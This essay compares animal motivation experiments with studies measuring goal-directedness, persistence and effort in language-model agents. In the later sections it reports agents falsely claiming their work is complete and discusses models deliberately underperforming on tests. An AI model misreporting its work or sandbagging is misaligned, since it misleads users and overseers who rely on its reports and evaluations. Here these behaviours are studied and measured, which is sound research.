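Like the hold-down task, the waiting task is one a rat can't do well in by pressing quickly. Its result makes poor control a plausible explanation for the high breakpoints, but it doesn't exclude stronger motivation, because a rat that wants food more might also find it harder to wait. In a separate group, the rats with the mutation ate more during the day at three months of age, and Plank and colleagues could not completely rule out that differences in metabolism affected how hard the rats worked for food.

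The McNamara and Plank groups found the same change in the breakpoint, and the only reasons to interpret it differently came from their other measurements. Neither group used the progressive hold-down task. It might have helped with the *Cdkn1c* mice in particular, because a mouse that only pokes faster should gain nothing from its speed when the reward depends on one long response.

### Choosing between work and free food

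Another approach, used in experiments on effort-based choice, is to let a rat either work for food it prefers or eat plainer food without working. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* describes a common version, in which five lever presses usually produce a sweet pellet while ordinary laboratory chow lies on the floor. Trained rats normally get most of their food by pressing and eat little of the chow. After low or moderate doses of drugs that block dopamine, they press much less and eat much more chow.

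These experiments mostly study too little activity rather than too much, but the problem is similar. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food might have lost its appetite, or it might still want food but be less willing to work for it. The breakpoint, which is the most presses the rat will make for one reward, falls in both cases. Free chow helps to distinguish them, because a rat without an appetite should leave the chow alone too.

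In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Effort-Related Choice Behavior*, Randall, Pardo and colleagues (2012) gave rats free chow and a lever that delivered pellets on a progressive ratio, where the number of presses required rises over the session. The rats therefore had to decide repeatedly whether the next pellet was worth the presses. A dopamine blocker reduced pressing but not how much chow the rats ate. Feeding the rats beforehand reduced both, as did a drug meant to suppress appetite.

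Randall, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The VMAT-2 Inhibitor Tetrabenazine Affects Effort-Related Decision Making*, used the same task to study tetrabenazine, a drug that depletes dopamine. The number of presses required for a pellet started at one and rose by one after every 15 pellets. Among the seven rats that pressed most after a dummy injection, the highest dose cut average presses in 30 minutes from 1,059 to 101 and raised chow intake from 5.3 to 8.4 grams. The rats still wanted food but largely stopped working for it. An appetite suppressant, this time a different one, again reduced both pressing and chow intake.

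The effect in these seven rats is probably smaller than it looks. Randall, Lee and colleagues chose them by their pressing on a single day, and some may have been unusually active that day and would have pressed less later even without the drug. In the whole group of 14, pressing still fell, but chow intake did not change significantly. The other seven rats had been eating over nine grams of chow from the start, so their intake could not rise much. A second experiment provides stronger evidence for a real shift. In it, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor reduced pressing and increased chow intake across all 12 rats.

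The fall in pressing was also reversible, and it reversed too quickly to have come from lasting damage or a forgotten skill. In another group, the four most active rats pressed about 1,961 times after dummy injections and 410 times after tetrabenazine. They pressed about 1,588 times when given tetrabenazine with a high dose of MSX-3, which blocks receptors for another chemical messenger, adenosine.

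Effort-based choice measures direction more directly than a breakpoint does, because the animal's total activity matters less than how it divides that activity between two foods. But the options differ in the work they require and the food they provide. Bailey, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociating the Effects of Dopamine D2 Receptors*, point out that a rat may switch to chow because pressing has come to seem like more work or because the pellet has come to seem less valuable.

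Two tasks tested these possibilities separately. In one, 16 mice chose between pressing one lever many times and holding another down once, for the same drop of milk. When the hold lasted ten seconds instead of five, the mice would make more presses to avoid it. Waiting time alone did not explain their choices, because the two options took different amounts of time even at the number of presses where a mouse chose each about equally often.

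In the other task, both options required the same kind of effort, pressing, but the rewards differed. The mice could press five times for sugar solution or between 10 and 80 times for a sugar pellet. When the solution was weaker, they would press more times for the pellet. The number of presses a mouse is willing to make measures how much more it values one reward than another.

Haloperidol, a dopamine blocker, changed how mice chose between types of effort, but not between rewards. On the drug, they chose a long hold over repeated presses more often. They took longer to start working on either lever and, once they had started, longer to finish a series of presses. They took no longer to finish a hold, which requires only one start. The drug seems to have made each action harder to begin, which adds up over 40 or 80 presses.

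The progressive-ratio and hold-down tasks require different kinds of effort, and a treatment can make one kind harder without affecting the other. A drug that makes it easier to start a press could raise the breakpoint and leave holding unchanged, without making the animal more restless when it has nothing to gain. That result would look much like the one with methamphetamine. To identify hyperactivity, an experimenter would also need to see an increase in activity that earns nothing, such as the very short presses in the hold-down task.

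An animal can work harder for a preferred food without preferring it more strongly. Earlier tests lasting about an hour had suggested that dopamine shifts an animal's choices toward food that it likes better but has to work for. *Putting desire on a budget* reports a longer-term test in which mice in their home cages could press a lever for sugar or a calorie-free sweetener, or eat chow for free. Mice with raised dopamine worked in longer but fewer bouts and reached higher breakpoints, but the proportion of preferred food to chow in their diet did not change.

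## Comparing what a language model does with what it can do

Before testing long lever holds, Bailey and colleagues trained their mice until all of them could do the task. Nobody can give language models equal skills in this way, so a model that stops early or does badly may already have done its best. Everitt and colleagues therefore judge each model against its own abilities. They test how well it does the parts of a task separately, then check whether it does them equally well within the whole task.

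In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) counted competence as part of goal-directedness instead of separating the two, because an incompetent agent with a bad goal poses less danger. In their simulated business, GPT-4o did better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo kept trying to exceed its budget. This result doesn't show whether GPT-4o was more strongly directed toward profit or just better at keeping track of money.

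### The formula

The measure of Everitt and colleagues combines three average results on the same task:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-use result − random result)

The random result is what an agent would get by choosing its actions at random. The full-use result is what the agent being tested would get by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means that the agent fully used its capabilities, a score of 0 means that it did only as well as chance, and a negative score means that it did worse. A score above 1 means that the experimenters underestimated its capabilities.

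Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, and each block is equally likely to have any height from 5 to 10 cm. Towers built from a random pair would average 15.0 cm. An agent that knew the exact heights would average 16.25 cm, but this agent can only estimate them, and it would average 16.0 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill. If its towers actually average 15.6 cm, its score is (15.6 − 15.0) / (16.0 − 15.0) = 0.6. A less skilled agent that could average at most 15.6 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

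### Estimating full use

Nobody can observe the full-use result directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from subtasks. For the two-block tower, which they call the Information Gathering task, the subtask is the test described earlier, estimating the height of a single block. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The experimenters record how far off the model's final estimate is. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times, averaged the readings and answered 9.26 cm, which was 0.20 cm too low.

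A simulation then applies these errors to the larger task. It takes the true block heights from one of the model's tower-building runs and adds to each an error drawn at random from the model's record. It picks the two blocks that now look tallest and notes their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the full-use result. Picking two blocks at random each time gives the random result.

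The other three tasks work in the same way but have more subtasks:

| Task | What the agent has to do | What the subtasks test |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible | Listing possible divisions, adding up heights, picking the best division |
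| Plan and Execute | Choose a division and also build the towers | The Cognitive Effort skills, plus building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All of these skills |

The Cognitive Effort task requires only thinking. Five blocks can be divided in 15 ways, so a model that settles for the first division it thinks of will often miss the best one. In Plan and Execute, the environment replaces about a fifth of the agent's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

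Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. They excluded runs that had not finished after a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Most of these came from the smaller models. Excluding these censored runs removes some of those in which a model was most active.

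### Fewer measurements in a larger task

Most models did not make full use of their capabilities, especially when they had to measure blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have done so on some tasks. On Plan and Execute, both scored very high without always building the best towers, because they built about as well as they had in the subtask. GPT-4o scored lower because it built towers almost perfectly when that was its only job, but did no better than the other models on the whole task.

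Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, but then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Transcript length does not fully explain the drop. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when given the whole task at once. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the main exception.

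A low count can also be a sign of good judgment. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to find the two tallest of four blocks. It measured all four once, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 measurements per block and built the tallest possible tower. Measuring the two short blocks again would have raised its activity without improving the result. The goal-directedness score depends on the height of the tower, so skipping unnecessary measurements doesn't lower it.

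The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the tasks overlap. Plan and Execute includes everything in Cognitive Effort, and the Combined task includes parts of all the others, so a model that falls short of its ability on one part will tend to score low on several tasks. A similar ranking on tasks that don't involve blocks would be stronger evidence.

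### Repeated measurement and repetition loops

Everitt and colleagues treat the number of measurements as a sign of goal-directedness in its own right. They also liken the height-estimation subtask to a progressive-ratio schedule. The two are similar because averaging n measurements divides the typical error of a single measurement by √n, so each halving of the error takes four times as many measurements. For an 8 cm block, one measurement has a typical error of 0.8 cm. Reducing this to 0.4 cm takes 4 measurements, 0.2 cm takes 16, and 0.1 cm takes 64.

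The experimenters did not limit or penalize measurements, or specify how much accuracy was worth. An agent that optimized only for accuracy would never stop measuring. A real model's stopping point therefore depends on factors the experimenters did not control, such as a trained preference for short answers.

The repetition loops mentioned earlier make the count even less reliable. The median number of measurements followed the goal-directedness ranking, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean followed it much less closely, because some of the weaker models got stuck. A few loops can reverse a ranking. Suppose a weak model takes 4 measurements in 27 of its 30 runs, but gets stuck in a loop and takes 60 in the other three. Its median is 4, but its mean is 9.6. A better model that takes 8 measurements every time has a higher median but a lower mean. If we judged by total activity, the weak model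 would seem more determined to get an accurate answer.

These loops are hard to detect because repeating a measurement is useful. Each reading differs a little from the last and improves the average, just as every extra press counts toward the reward on a progressive ratio schedule. *DeLoop* defines a loop as repeated calls that return the same result, so a filter based on that definition would miss these loops.

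Loops also seem to become more common when a task is too hard for the model. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At low temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token less random, a small Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and a much larger one in 37%. Another small model looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones.

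These loops occurred in written reasoning, but loops in actions may follow the same pattern. If they do, an experimenter who makes a task steadily harder will see weak models become more active and could mistake this for persistence. Taking the median across runs helps only if a model loops in fewer than half of them.

Pipis and colleagues explain how a model can learn to loop from examples that mostly make progress. Suppose the examples take a useful step 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. The useful step varies from problem to problem, and the model can't identify it among five candidates, so it splits the 70% evenly and gives each candidate a probability of 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most likely single action, and a model that always takes the most likely action will return to the start every time.

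Repetition also reinforces itself, because the more often a model has repeated a text, the higher the probability it assigns to continuing it. A higher temperature prevents most loops, but the small models' responses remain longer than necessary. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning models that loop through meaningful steps of logic, which the usual methods for removing repeated text don't catch.

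### Rebuilding a fallen tower

In another test by Everitt and colleagues, the agent has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses when it reaches a preset height. The agent then reads that strong winds are making construction very difficult and that it can either stop or start over. In one run, a version of GPT-4 stopped after its five-block tower collapsed, reasoning that the task might not be feasible. Gemini 1.5 Pro had stacked 11 blocks when its tower collapsed, and it started over and completed the tower.

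This test is closer to persistence as defined earlier, because the agent suffers a setback and has to decide whether to continue. A simple loop also can't produce a good result, because rebuilding the tower takes 28 actions to pick up and place 14 different blocks, and repeating any one action achieves nothing. In this respect the test resembles the progressive hold-down task. But an agent with a general tendency to keep going might also start over, even if it wasn't trying to build a tall tower.

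The results are hard to interpret because the reported measure, the average height each model reached, depends on building skill as well as on the decision to continue. Stopping can also be sensible, since an agent that has just read about strong winds has reason to expect another collapse. Two agents equally committed to building the tower could choose differently because only one expects the wind to continue. The heights matched the goal-directedness ranking except among the Gemini models, which were three of the eight models in the study.

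### Telling a model to try harder

If a model has unused ability, encouragement might bring it out. Everitt and colleagues added to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions either "Really go for it" or a statement that the answer doesn't matter. In the Information Gathering task, the model did better with the encouragement and worse with the discouragement, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below the result estimated for full use of its abilities. The effect doesn't show in every run. In two example transcripts of the height-estimation subtask, the model took five measurements whichever prompt it got.

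*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with more than 1,300 tasks. Prompts that called a task meaningless or futile led every model to write shorter answers, and a language model acting as judge rated those answers lower for both effort and performance. Encouraging prompts had mixed effects. Prompts that threatened a loss of money led every model to write more, but neither kind consistently improved performance. An experimenter who counted only tokens could therefore mistake longer answers for better use of ability.

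The discouraging prompts are also hard to interpret because they work partly as instructions. The futility prompt includes the words "there is no point in trying hard", so a model that tries less may be doing what the prompt suggests. Nahum and colleagues also let models choose between two tasks. The models strongly avoided a task described as futile and more often chose one with a promised payment or a threatened punishment. These choices are better evidence about direction than the length of an answer, although a model could also treat the descriptions as hints about which task the user wants done.

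Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that neither threatening models nor offering them tips had a meaningful effect on their accuracy on challenging academic tests. Results on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but not in a predictable direction.

A small experiment with an agent suggests the same thing. In *Trust Over Fear*, WUJI (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate nine software problems. Threats of replacement raised the average number of steps for the whole set from 27.6 to 30.8, which was not a significant change. A prompt that expressed trust in the agent raised it to 48.0, and the agent found more faults. But that prompt also contained a debugging method, so the improvement may have come from better advice rather than greater motivation. WUJI is a pseudonym, and the author was testing their own prompt.

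### What a score can hide

The formula works only if the subtasks measure what a model can do. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask requires less motivation than a long task. If a model holds back on the subtasks too, the estimate of its capabilities will be too low and its score too high. For example, a model that always takes two measurements when it could take twenty would score about 1, because it makes equally little effort on the subtasks and the full task.

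Everitt and colleagues reply that the models would not have done worse on the larger tasks if the subtasks had required just as much motivation. This is a good reason to think that the models tried harder on the subtasks, but it doesn't show that they tried their hardest. Thomas Kwa suggests in the online post *GDM paper* that an unexpectedly low score could warn of a model that deliberately underperforms on tests. The same problem limits this use, because the warning would fail if the model also underperformed on the subtasks.

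The model must also work out how the subtasks fit together, or a low score may reflect poor planning. The transcripts suggest that the models nearly always did. But on the three tasks that involved two towers, all the models needed a hint before they reliably recognized that their first idea might not be the best. For example, the instructions for Cognitive Effort include a reminder that the task effectively requires assessing every possible division. The reminder is partly a request for effort, so the models might have scored lower without it.

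A model may also have other goals, such as keeping its answers short and finishing promptly, which developers may have trained into it. These goals conflict with careful measurement, much as an animal's need to save energy conflicts with working for food. A low score could then come from a strong preference for brevity rather than weak pursuit of a tall tower. This preference might also explain why models measure each block less often in larger tasks, since measuring every block five times takes five actions with one block and 25 with five.

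The score can also miss large differences in effort. With three blocks, an agent that measures each block once and picks the two highest readings will average about 16.1 cm. Measuring each block five times raises the average only to about 16.2 cm. An agent that could take five measurements per block but took only one would still score about 0.9. By Kwa's reading, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95% and GPT-4 scores over 70%, which leaves little room to measure improvement in later models. He also notes that the method needs tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks whose results predict performance on the whole task. Many ordinary jobs for agents do not divide this way.

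### Later models

There seems to be no published rerun of these experiments on newer models. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models in 2025, but the models often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a later set of block-building tests, in which an agent using OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 60% to 80% of solvable cases. The benchmark measures success, time and cost but does not compare the agent's results with its abilities on subtasks.

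In other experiments, agents still gathered too little information. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two peers, one better than the other. They usually settled on one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. An agent could therefore be active in every round and still learn very little about the other peer.

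In the closest recent comparison, *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. When the models had all the facts from the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable. When they had to get some of the facts by asking a simulated human operator, the figure rose to between 58% and 98%. The models could usually make a workable plan, but they often failed to get the information they needed for it.

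Tang and colleagues also tested whether the models asked about the right things by pairing facts that change the best plan with similar facts that do not. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline does not. The irrelevant facts work somewhat like a useless lever, because an agent that asks about everything will uncover both kinds. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant ones, so their questions were only slightly selective. On large tasks, asking more questions did not fix the first plan. But Tang and colleagues did not separately test whether the models could identify the important questions, so the poor results may reflect a lack of skill rather than a failure to use it.

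## Giving agents more work for the same goal

In a progressive-ratio schedule, a rat must do more and more of something it can already do. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a test that keeps each piece of work easy and increases the number of pieces. An agent that stops partway through such a task probably hasn't reached the limit of its skill, so its stopping point is better evidence of how persistent it is. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushBench, a benchmark built on this idea. Unlike the falling-tower test, PushBench adds work without setting the agent back.

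### Counting only finished work

In PushBench's main test, an agent searches a real software project for items, such as tests or pieces of documentation, that fit a description, and submits their identifiers. The target is 10, 25, 50 or 100 valid items, with nine tasks at each target. An external checker counts the different valid items submitted, and the run succeeds only if the count reaches the target.

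Suppose two agents must each find 50 items. One submits 40 different valid items and stops. The other submits the same five items repeatedly until it runs out of steps. Both fail, and the number of actions doesn't show which made more progress, so Cai and colleagues also record how each run goes wrong. Premature stopping means the agent gives up or turns to the user before reaching the target, without claiming to have finished. False completion means it claims to have finished while the checker's count is still below the target. Repeated work includes submitting an item twice and retrying failed work without making progress.

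These measures show how misleading activity can be. The results below come from agents built with LangGraph, a software library for agents:

| Model and harness | Success | Average valid items | Duplicate submissions | Stopped early | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, standard | 8% | 5.4 | 87% | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 17% | 11.8 | 66% | 58% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4, with added memory | 72% | 36.7 | 0.5% | 28% | 0% |
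| GPT-5.4, with progress tracking | 78% | 41.8 | 0% | 0% | 22% |

Persistence can't be measured only by whether a model stops early. In the standard harness, GPT-5.4 stopped early in more than half of its runs, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini never did. But most of GPT-4.1 mini's submissions were duplicates, and it found fewer than half as many valid items as GPT-5.4.

The harness, the software surrounding the model, also matters a great deal. In a second standard harness, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 30.6% of tasks instead of 16.7%, and its duplicate rate was 0.112 instead of 0.663. The paper's appendix gives 0.867 rather than 0.663, so the exact difference is uncertain. But the model, tasks and step limits were the same, so a large difference in repeated work must come mainly from the harness.

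### Lost count or lost motivation

Success fell sharply as the targets grew, but this doesn't necessarily reflect weak persistence, because the larger targets also required a faster pace. The limits were 30, 60, 100 and 180 steps for targets of 10, 25, 50 and 100 items, so the number of steps per item fell from 3.0 to 2.4, 2.0 and 1.8. An agent can submit several items in one step, so even the largest target is achievable. But an agent that never gives up and finds one new valid item every two steps would meet the first three targets and have only 90 of the 100 items when its 180 steps ran out. Its success rate would drop from 100% to zero at the last target with no change in persistence.

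Cai and colleagues also tried a harness that prevents the agent from stopping until the checker's count reaches the target. If early stopping were the main problem, this should nearly solve it. For GPT-5.4 in LangGraph, success rose only from 16.7% to 22.2%, and much of the extra work was repetition, which raised the duplicate rate. In the other harness, where GPT-5.4 repeated itself far less, the same change raised success from 30.6% to 47.2%.

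A third version of the harness, which tracks the agent's progress, helped much more. It records which items the agent has submitted and which search pages the agent has seen. It also removes duplicates, moves repeated searches on to the next unread page, and blocks early stopping. With it, the three models tested reached 69% to 78% success, with no duplicates.

This gain overstates the effect of memory, because the harness does some of the agent's work. GPT-4.1 mini did about as well with the harness as GPT-5.4, which suggests that the model's own choices no longer mattered much. When Cai and colleagues removed the part of the harness that submits items the agent has already come across, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 72% to 44%.

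The memory add-on provides cleaner evidence because it gives the agent a record of its earlier actions and submissions without preventing it from stopping. With it, GPT-5.4's success rose from 17% to 72% and its rate of premature stopping fell by half, so much of what looked like giving up seems to have come from losing track of the work. GPT-4.1 mini did no better with memory. GPT-4.1 submitted almost no duplicates with it, but about 42% of its runs ended without success, premature stopping or an exhausted budget. These runs were presumably false completions, so the model could avoid repeating itself and still misjudge whether it had finished.

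In another set of tasks, agents had to complete between 3 and 20 small jobs, such as checking a table or correcting information about a file. None of the three models completed any task in the standard harnesses, and GPT-5.4 had no jobs accepted. If an agent fails at the first job, we can't tell how long it would persist. The problem may lie in how the model and harness work together, because the standard harnesses also scored zero on a related set of coding repairs, while a ready-made coding agent called Aider succeeded 92% of the time.

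Commercial coding agents also did better on the main test. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.4, each completed seven of nine tasks with 50 items but only three of nine with 100. A prompt telling them to keep a checklist of their progress did not change these numbers. Nine tasks per target is a small sample. The average number of valid items also stayed high at the larger target, so some of the failures may have been near misses rather than the agents giving up early.

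### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

A well-known result looks more like giving up. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four kinds of puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

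At first, the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew. Near the size where their accuracy fell to about zero, they began to write less, although most responses were well below the 64,000-token limit. The decline was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models may have been avoiding long answers rather than failing to reason. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the token limit. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

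This objection explains only part of the result. Most models failed before nine disks, where the list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens, as Lawsen acknowledges. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before a model could run out of tokens. Giving the models the solution method didn't help. A model can show that it knows the method by writing a program, but it may still make a mistake when carrying out hundreds of moves.

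Lawsen also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, so a model that stopped trying would have been right. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version of the paper, along with the Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks.

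*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, and it used fewer tokens per request there. But when two copies of the model took turns, they kept using many tokens even when they failed, often moving disks back and forth without end. The fall in activity therefore depends on the setup as well as the puzzle's difficulty. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs but used the most tokens on two much smaller puzzles with few solutions.

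Later models don't all show the same decline. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on block-stacking problems of increasing size. When the model succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. Its failures clustered at the highest token counts, and it did not switch to shorter reasoning on the hardest problems. If an output limit cut off some of the failed attempts, those attempts can't show where the model would have stopped.

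*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found a similar steady increase for GPT-5.2 on several simpler problems. The model solved nearly all of them, so the experiment didn't test what happens on problems beyond its ability. Accuracy can still collapse in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzles and found that accuracy dropped abruptly as the puzzles grew. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

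### Whether the curve shows a breakpoint

The size at which reasoning starts to shrink differs from a breakpoint, although both involve a requirement that keeps rising. A rat reaches its breakpoint when it stops pressing, whether or not it still could. The models usually gave a wrong answer rather than declining to continue. Shojaee and colleagues also analyzed only responses in the requested format, so their results may have left out any model that openly gave up halfway.

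A model's success rate can fall sharply without any loss of persistence. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it has a 73% chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight. With ten disks, it would fail almost every time even if it put the same effort into every move.

The fall in reasoning length needs a separate explanation. The model may have given up, settled early on a wrong solution, or learned in training to favor short answers. To identify a breakpoint, an experimenter would need to show that the model could carry out a longer solution. It would also help to show that the model continues further when success is worth more, as hungry rats do. None of these puzzle experiments varied the value of success.

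### When agents end long runs

Tests that last for hours show more directly when agents stop working. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Agents can submit improved versions of their work throughout a run, and the best score counts. The agents ended 66% of the runs themselves, after using a median of 32% of the time allowed.

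Four of the models show how much persistence and productivity can differ. The last two columns give the points gained after the first 5% of the time limit, divided either by all the remaining time or only by the part in which the agent was working:

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of time used | Gain by time allowed | Gain by time worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |
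| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

GPT-5.5 ranked last of the seven models by time allowed but second by time worked. Ranking by time worked gives an advantage to agents that stop early, because progress is usually fastest at the start. But when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early period, Gemini 3.1 Pro still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third.

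The agents tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score. Only 26% of these last submissions set a new best, compared with 47% of earlier ones in the same runs. Other runs of the same model on the same task, with similar scores at the stopping point, gained another 4.8 points on average by continuing. In 87% of the runs that agents ended, they claimed in their final message that the work was complete. Agents may therefore stop early because they habitually treat submission as the end of a job, rather than because they judge that more effort isn't worthwhile.

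Other tests have found the same mixture of early stopping and mistaken claims. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle long tasks on behalf of patients, agents ended 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs themselves, and only 21% reached the limit on actions. Of the final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from runs that had missed a required outcome.

The amount of work left undone can help explain why an agent stopped early. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit, which distinguishes agents that stop just short of success from those that leave most of the task unfinished. Kimi K2.6 had earned an average credit of only 0.11 when it stopped early, which looks more like abandoning the task. An agent that stops when almost finished is more likely to have overlooked a requirement.

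Long runs also show that unsuccessful actions aren't necessarily aimless. In one 12-hour run in *EdgeBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but that score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The agent used feedback from failed attempts to find the largest remaining error and work on it. A separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 compared continuous 12-hour runs with six fresh two-hour attempts at each task. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best of the fresh attempts averaged 36.1, so earlier work in a run helped with later work.

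### When long runs break down

A long run can also mean that the agent is struggling. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the work a task requires from the work an agent does, since repeated failures can stretch a 20-operation task to 80 operations.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tried to detect the moment when an agent's behavior becomes incoherent, which they call a meltdown. They looked at the last five tool calls and calculated their entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its calls across different tools:

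H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that used tool i. A meltdown begins when H passes a threshold after a sharp rise. Across 23,392 runs of ten open models, the stronger models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%. Khanal and colleagues suggest this is because those models attempt more ambitious strategies.

The measure may explain part of this result. Five calls to five different tools give an entropy of 1.61, the highest possible value for five calls, even if they form a sensible sequence of searching, reading, editing, testing and saving. Five calls to the same tool give zero. The agent that opened one file sixty times would therefore never count as having a meltdown, although Khanal and colleagues describe such loops as part of the problem. Entropy can reveal a sudden change in behavior, but not whether the new behavior still serves the goal.

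They also found that adding memory did not improve any of the ten models' performance on long tasks, and often made it worse. This limits what we can conclude from PushBench, where a record of past submissions prevents the most common mistake. In a task that doesn't depend on keeping count, a longer record may give the agent more to read without helping it choose its next action.

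## Giving effort a price or a limit

In most tests of AI agents, including the height-estimation test, the agent loses nothing by trying again, so its activity reveals little about how much it would do for the goal. Experimenters can change this by limiting the agent's actions or making it give something up to act. They use the word "effort" for several different changes, which reveal different things about goal pursuit.

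### Four things called effort

A hard limit ends the run after a fixed number of steps or tokens. An agent that doesn't know about the limit can't plan around it, so the test shows only how far the agent gets before the cutoff. An agent that knows it has 50 calls for ten repairs has to decide how to divide them, since a call used on one repair is unavailable for the others. How it divides them is evidence about what it is trying to achieve. But if there is only one repair and leftover calls are worth nothing, even a known limit gives the agent no reason to stop early.

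A stated price deducts points from the agent's score for each action, for example one point per tool call when the repair is worth 100. This method is the closest to experiments that make an animal work for food. It can show whether the agent does more for a larger reward and less when the deduction is larger, although the deduction is only a number in the agent's instructions.

A reasoning-effort setting controls how much a model writes to itself before it answers or acts. It directly changes activity without changing the value of the task, so longer reasoning at a higher setting is not evidence of a stronger goal. The setting is more useful for checking other tests. If a supposed measure of goal-directedness rises with the setting while the agent's results stay the same, the measure is probably tracking activity.

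Developers can also subtract a penalty for time or tokens used from the reward during training. The trained agent may then stop early out of habit, even when nobody mentions a penalty. Comparing the agent with the same model trained without the penalty can show what the penalty changed.

### When to stop trying

Suppose success is worth V, the next attempt costs c, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. The attempt gains pV on average, so it is worth making when pV is greater than c. The cost of earlier attempts doesn't affect this comparison, because the agent can't recover it. Earlier failures matter only if they change p.

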